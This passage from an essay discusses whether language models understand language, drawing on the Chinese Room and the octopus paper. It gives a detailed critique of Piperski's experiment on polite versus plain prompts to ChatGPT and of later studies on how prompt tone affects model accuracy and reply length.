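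According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, and the man is only a part of it, like a computer's processor. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still have no idea what the symbols mean. Defenders can say that this begs the question, because the memorised program might amount to a second mind in the same head. The man would then be speaking for only one of the two minds when he sincerely says "I don't understand".

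Mikhailov (2026), in *Мыслят ли большие языковые модели?* ("Do Large Language Models Think?"), gives a more general reason to distrust such reports. He starts from Leibniz's remark that music is a hidden exercise in arithmetic by a mind that doesn't know it is counting. If people can't observe how their own thinking works, introspection can't show whether a machine thinks. Mikhailov holds that a language model has understanding "in a functional sense". He would ask which computations thinking requires and whether the model performs them. That question is easier to investigate, but anyone who thinks understanding must be conscious will say it is a different question.

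Large language models make the room harder to picture. Samorodov (2025), a master's student at Moscow State University, proposed a "Chinese neuro-room" to represent them. Programmers wrote the rules in Searle's room, but a model's rules are its billions of weights. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce each token, or roughly two per weight. A man doing one operation per second would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token. Intuitions about such a process are hard to trust, though Searle would say that more arithmetic adds no meaning.

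The slides don't show which side Piperski took. Shortly before the chess examples, he quoted Wikipedia's definition of intelligence, which includes understanding and applying abstract concepts, but the slide has no comment on whether machines qualify. In his 2024 article, Piperski doesn't discuss whether language models understand either. The closest he comes is a remark about people's attitudes, that "we" are not yet ready to see AI as a full subject that decides how polite to be based on its own feelings. He also mentions "incorrect understanding" of context as a possible cause of rudeness in AI, but people often talk about software this way, so the phrase isn't good evidence of a theory of machine understanding.

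### What linguists disagree about

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, which became known as the octopus paper, according to New York Magazine's *You Are Not a Parrot*. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things that people use language to get across. Understanding means getting from the expression to the intent. A model trained only on text has the expressions without the intents, so in Bender and Koller's view it has nothing to learn the connection from.

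In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one speaker. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus does not know what bears or sticks are.

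Today's chatbots can give reasonable advice about bears, so the example no longer works as a prediction of what models will say. Bender and Koller can reply that people have written a lot about bears, and that the model is repeating connections those writers made. But if every success counts as a sign that the text already contained the answer, it is unclear what a text-only model could do to prove them wrong. Their argument is stronger as a claim about training. They accept that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with something else, such as pictures or the results of running code, so the important evidence for them is what the system learned from. ChatGPT's training also uses human judgements of its answers, so it does not learn from form alone.

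Futrell and Mahowald make a different claim, that linguists can learn something about language from language models. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse as equally remote from English, since neither had ever occurred. This zero-count problem is a good objection to simple n-gram models. Neural models have since learned agreement, clauses within clauses and other structures that earlier statistical models failed to capture. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that linguists have to rethink what can be learned from examples, but they don't think models replace linguistic theory.

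In a set of lecture slides, Futrell (2026) compares language models to artificial networks for vision, which helped to explain how animals detect edges even though they don't capture everything about seeing. Others doubt that the comparison extends to language. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) point out in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that children learn from several orders of magnitude less data. They compare the relevance of language models to that of aeroplanes for understanding how birds fly. Müller (2025) says in *Large Language Models* that the models are not linguistic theories at all. Futrell and Mahowald can accept much of this, because they treat a model as something to experiment on.

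Futrell and Mahowald also look for different evidence than Bender and Koller do. Besides minimal pairs and studies of a model's internal states, they recommend controlling the training text and then testing the model on sentences unlike anything in it. Success would show that the model had generalised, but not that it knew what the sentences were about. They themselves warn that a model can master linguistic form without mastering its function.

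## Piperski's experiment with polite and plain prompts to ChatGPT

In his 2024 article on politeness, Piperski gave ChatGPT the same problems but changed how he asked it to solve them, a test a little like Futrell and Mahowald's minimal pairs. He writes that people are polite to one another partly out of habit and partly to get what they want, and that the second reason might apply to AI too, if a more polite prompt gets a better answer.

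### The set-up

The problems came from *Русский медвежонок* ("Russian Bear Cub"), a Russian linguistics contest for schools. Piperski chose them because many are unusual enough for a model's answers to vary, and because they all have the same format, with five options and one correct answer.

He started with the ten easiest problems from the 2023 paper for sixth- and seventh-year pupils. He gave all ten to ChatGPT 4.0 four times, asking only for the letters of the answers. It gave the same letter every time on six problems, so he dropped those and kept the other four.

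He then wrote two prompts. The polite one begins "Please solve the 4 problems given below", continues "I would be grateful if you printed explanations and answers" and ends "Thank you!" The plain one is "Solve 4 problems. Print explanations and answers." He gave ChatGPT each prompt five times, always with all four problems.

| Prompt | Median length of reply | Average correct out of 4 | Total correct out of 20 |
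|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 2,008 characters | 3.6 | 18 |
| Plain | 1,615 characters | 2.2 | 11 |

Piperski suggests that more polite prompts encourage longer replies, and that longer replies are more accurate because they spell out more of the reasoning. The link between reasoning and accuracy is plausible, because reasoning the model has already written can influence the answer that follows.

### Two of the replies

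The article prints one reply to each prompt. Piperski says he picked them deliberately, because they fit the overall pattern.

| Problem | Correct answer | Reply to polite prompt | Reply to plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Ivan is not a character in Russian folk tales? | *Иван-чай* (fireweed, a plant) | Correct | Correct |
| Which phrase with *из-за* does not usually describe a cause? | *из-за границы* (from abroad) | Correct | Correct |
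| Which noun combines with numerals? | *рыбина* (a fish) | Correct | *курятина* (chicken meat) |
| Which verb does not become another verb when *от-* changes to *о-*? | *отсмеяться* (to finish laughing) | Correct | *отказаться* (to refuse) |

The verb problem fits his explanation well. In the reply to the polite prompt, ChatGPT changed the prefix of all five verbs in turn and found that *осмеяться* does not exist. In the reply to the plain prompt, it named *отказаться* straight away, although changing that prefix gives *оказаться* ("to turn out"), a very common verb. It then treated *осмеяться* as a real word in its explanation.

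Better reasoning can't explain why the reply to the polite prompt gets the point on the *рыбина* problem, because both replies give wrong explanations. All five nouns end in *-ина*, but four are kinds of meat (pork, beef, mutton and chicken), which Russian speakers don't count, just as English speakers don't say "two porks". A *рыбина* is a single fish, usually a big one, so *две рыбины* ("two fish") is normal. In the reply to the polite prompt, ChatGPT chose *рыбина* but explained that the word is rare and doesn't go with numerals the way the others do, which would be a reason to rule it out. In the other reply, it chose *курятина* ("chicken") because one can say "two kilograms of chicken", but there the numeral counts the kilograms, and the same phrase works with pork.

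The reply to the polite prompt has 1,998 characters, 383 more than the other reply's 1,615. Most of the extra length is copied text rather than reasoning. Before discussing each problem, the longer reply copies out all five options, and these lists take up roughly 370 characters.

The order of explanation and answer may matter more than length. The longer reply explains each problem and then answers it, while the shorter one answers first and then explains. An explanation that comes after the answer can't improve it. Both prompts asked for "explanations and answers", in that order, so this wording doesn't account for the difference. If the other eight replies followed the same pattern, order would explain the scores better than length does.

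### How much the numbers support

The polite prompt is also longer than the plain one, with 18 words in Russian to the plain one's 7, and only the polite one says that the problems are "given below". A chattier prompt might get a chattier reply even without "please" or "thank you". A long but neutral prompt would have helped to separate the effect of politeness from that of wordiness.

Choosing problems with unstable answers was a sensible way to look for an effect, since a problem that ChatGPT always gets right can't show one. But this choice also makes the effect look bigger. If ChatGPT always solved the six discarded problems with either prompt, its scores on all ten would be 96 and 82 percent, a gap of 14 points, instead of 90 and 55 percent, a gap of 35.

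The sample is also smaller than it looks. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a probability of about 0.03 that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 18 against 11 out of 20. But the test assumes 20 independent trials for each prompt, and these were four problems repeated five times. If ChatGPT failed the same two problems nearly every time with the plain prompt, those two would account for all nine of its errors. More runs would give a better estimate for these four problems but would not show whether the result holds for others. Counting each problem as one trial leaves only four trials. Even if the polite prompt had done better on all four, chance alone would favor one prompt or the other on every problem one time in eight.

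Piperski says the experiment shouldn't be taken too seriously. He used only 14 prompts (four to select the problems and ten to compare the wordings), tested one model on a narrow set of tasks, and did not compare different ways of being polite. He presents the experiment as a reason to run larger tests, especially of models that people use in Russian.

### Larger tests of tone

Piperski cites *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), in which Yin, Wang and colleagues tested eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. On 5,700 English exam questions, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 55 percent with the most polite prompt to 28 percent with the rudest, and GPT-3.5's fell from 60 to 52. GPT-4 scored between 74 and 79 percent with no clear trend, and did slightly better with the rudest prompt than with the most polite one. Piperski concludes that the best level depends on the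 model, the language and the task, and that a middle level is usually a safe choice. But his own plain prompt isn't rude, and between the most polite and the middle levels, the English scores differed by only a few points, not always in favour of politeness.

In the same study, the models' summaries of English news articles got shorter as the prompts became less polite, which fits the first step of Piperski's explanation. At the rudest level, however, summaries from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got longer again, and the quality scores hardly changed across all levels. Summarising a news story takes less step-by-step reasoning than solving a linguistics problem, so the stable scores are only weak evidence against the second step.

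Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) studied reply length more closely in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*. They simulated 18,000 conversations in which one language model played a cook with a particular manner and another gave advice. All three advising models wrote more for impolite cooks than for polite and engaged ones. One of them, a DeepSeek model, averaged 66 words per recipe step for impolite cooks and 50 for polite and engaged ones. The longer replies contained about the same amount of information or slightly less. Cooks who asked many questions got 60 to 90 percent more words than terse ones, but only about 20 to 40 percent more facts. So politeness is not the only thing that makes replies longer, and much of the extra text may add little information.

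Dobariya and Kumar (2025) got the opposite result to Piperski's on accuracy. For *Mind Your Tone*, they gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It scored 80.8 percent with very polite prompts, 82.2 with neutral ones and 84.8 with very rude ones such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." The differences were statistically significant over ten runs, but every run used the same 50 questions, and four percentage points is only two of them.

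In a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) retested GPT-4o and added 570 questions from a standard benchmark. On the 50 questions, neutral prompts now did worst, and very polite and very rude ones scored almost the same. On the 570, all three tones scored between 81.0 and 81.3 percent. Tone affected other models more. GPT-5-nano's score fell from 82.4 percent with neutral prompts to 71.2 with threats, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's fell from 70.9 to 60.5 with extravagant flattery. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with threats than with any other tone.

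Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) also found that tone had little effect in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* They tested three tones on three models in six subjects. Of the 54 comparisons, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. In one of the four, GPT-4o mini did worse on philosophy questions with a very polite prompt than with a neutral one.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison for Piperski's pilot. Their *Prompting Science Report 1* compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" by asking GPT-4o 198 very hard science questions a hundred times with each wording. On one question the success rates differed by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Across all the questions, the difference was negligible. A researcher who picked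 four of the questions that were sensitive to wording could have found a large effect in favor of either politeness or giving orders.

None of this work used Russian, and results may not carry over from one language to another. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. In Spanish, all five models tested scored highest with blunt, challenging prompts. In English, GPT-4o mini did best with a bare command and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with friendly politeness. However, the scores combine automatic measures such as readability and conciseness, and do not show whether the answers were correct.

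### Testing the explanation itself

Piperski could still be right about why his polite prompt did better. Both *Mind Your Tone* papers and Cai and colleagues told the models to print only a letter and not to explain, which rules out the longer written reasoning his explanation depends on. Dobariya and Kumar make a related guess that tone affects how much hidden reasoning some models do before answering. In their initial tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40 percent between tones, but they call the mechanism speculative.

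Linguistics puzzles are well suited to testing whether reasoning helps language models. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad to see whether its step-by-step reasoning helped it do better than earlier models. But o1 differs from those models in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

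A cleaner experiment would use one model, a few hundred contest problems and four prompts: a polite and a plain version of a request for explanations followed by answers, and the same two versions of a request for answer letters only. If Piperski is right, politeness should help when the model explains and make little difference when it gives only letters.

### Greetings, thanks and farewells

The rest of the article is about manners, and Piperski gives no counts for these observations. People call a voice assistant by name ("Alisa!" or "Okay, Google") but don't usually say hello to it, and with a text chatbot they don't even use a name. They may thank it in the middle of a conversation, typically before asking for a change: "Thank you! Now write the same list, but separated by commas." Once they have the result, they usually leave without thanking it or saying goodbye. He adds that people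 don't usually say goodbye to one another in messaging apps either, so AI is not the only cause.

Piperski thinks the missing thanks show that people see AI as an instrument. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also describe it as a tool that users direct. They found that the user led and the AI assisted in 72 percent of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, though this figure doesn't measure politeness. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) studied English chat logs from 2023 in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* and found that when people said thank you, they typically did so in their last message. This is compatible with Piperski's remark that closing thanks are rare, but not with the idea that thanks usually come with another request.

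Whether people say goodbye to a chatbot seems to depend on what they use it for. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the most involved conversations. These were largely chats for company or conversation, where people have more reason to say goodbye than after getting a list with commas.

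Piperski also presents an argument against being polite to machines at all. The French philosopher Gaspard Koenig called a chapter of his 2019 book on AI "Don't Say Thank You to a Robot". His children had been asking Amazon's voice assistant, "Alexa, could you please tell me what time it is?" Koenig objects that nobody says "please" to a washing machine, a car or a word processor, and he wants to keep a clear line between talking to people and talking to AI. His objection would stand even if polite prompts led to better scores on contest problems, because he is worried about treating a machine as a person. But his comparison is inexact, because "please" is part of a language model's input and can affect its output. A user could include it for the same reason as any other wording that works.

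Piperski neither accepts nor rejects Koenig's view. He notes that people have little reason to fear embarrassing themselves in front of a chatbot or a robot vacuum cleaner, which removes one of the usual motives for politeness. When a machine is polite to them, he writes, people generally expect set phrases in set situations. Drivers bored with the default voice of Yandex's navigation app can switch to Optimus Prime from *Transformers*, who calls them scrapyard junk when they get lost. Users choose this rudeness themselves, which fits Piperski's remark that people are not yet ready to treat AI as a full subject.
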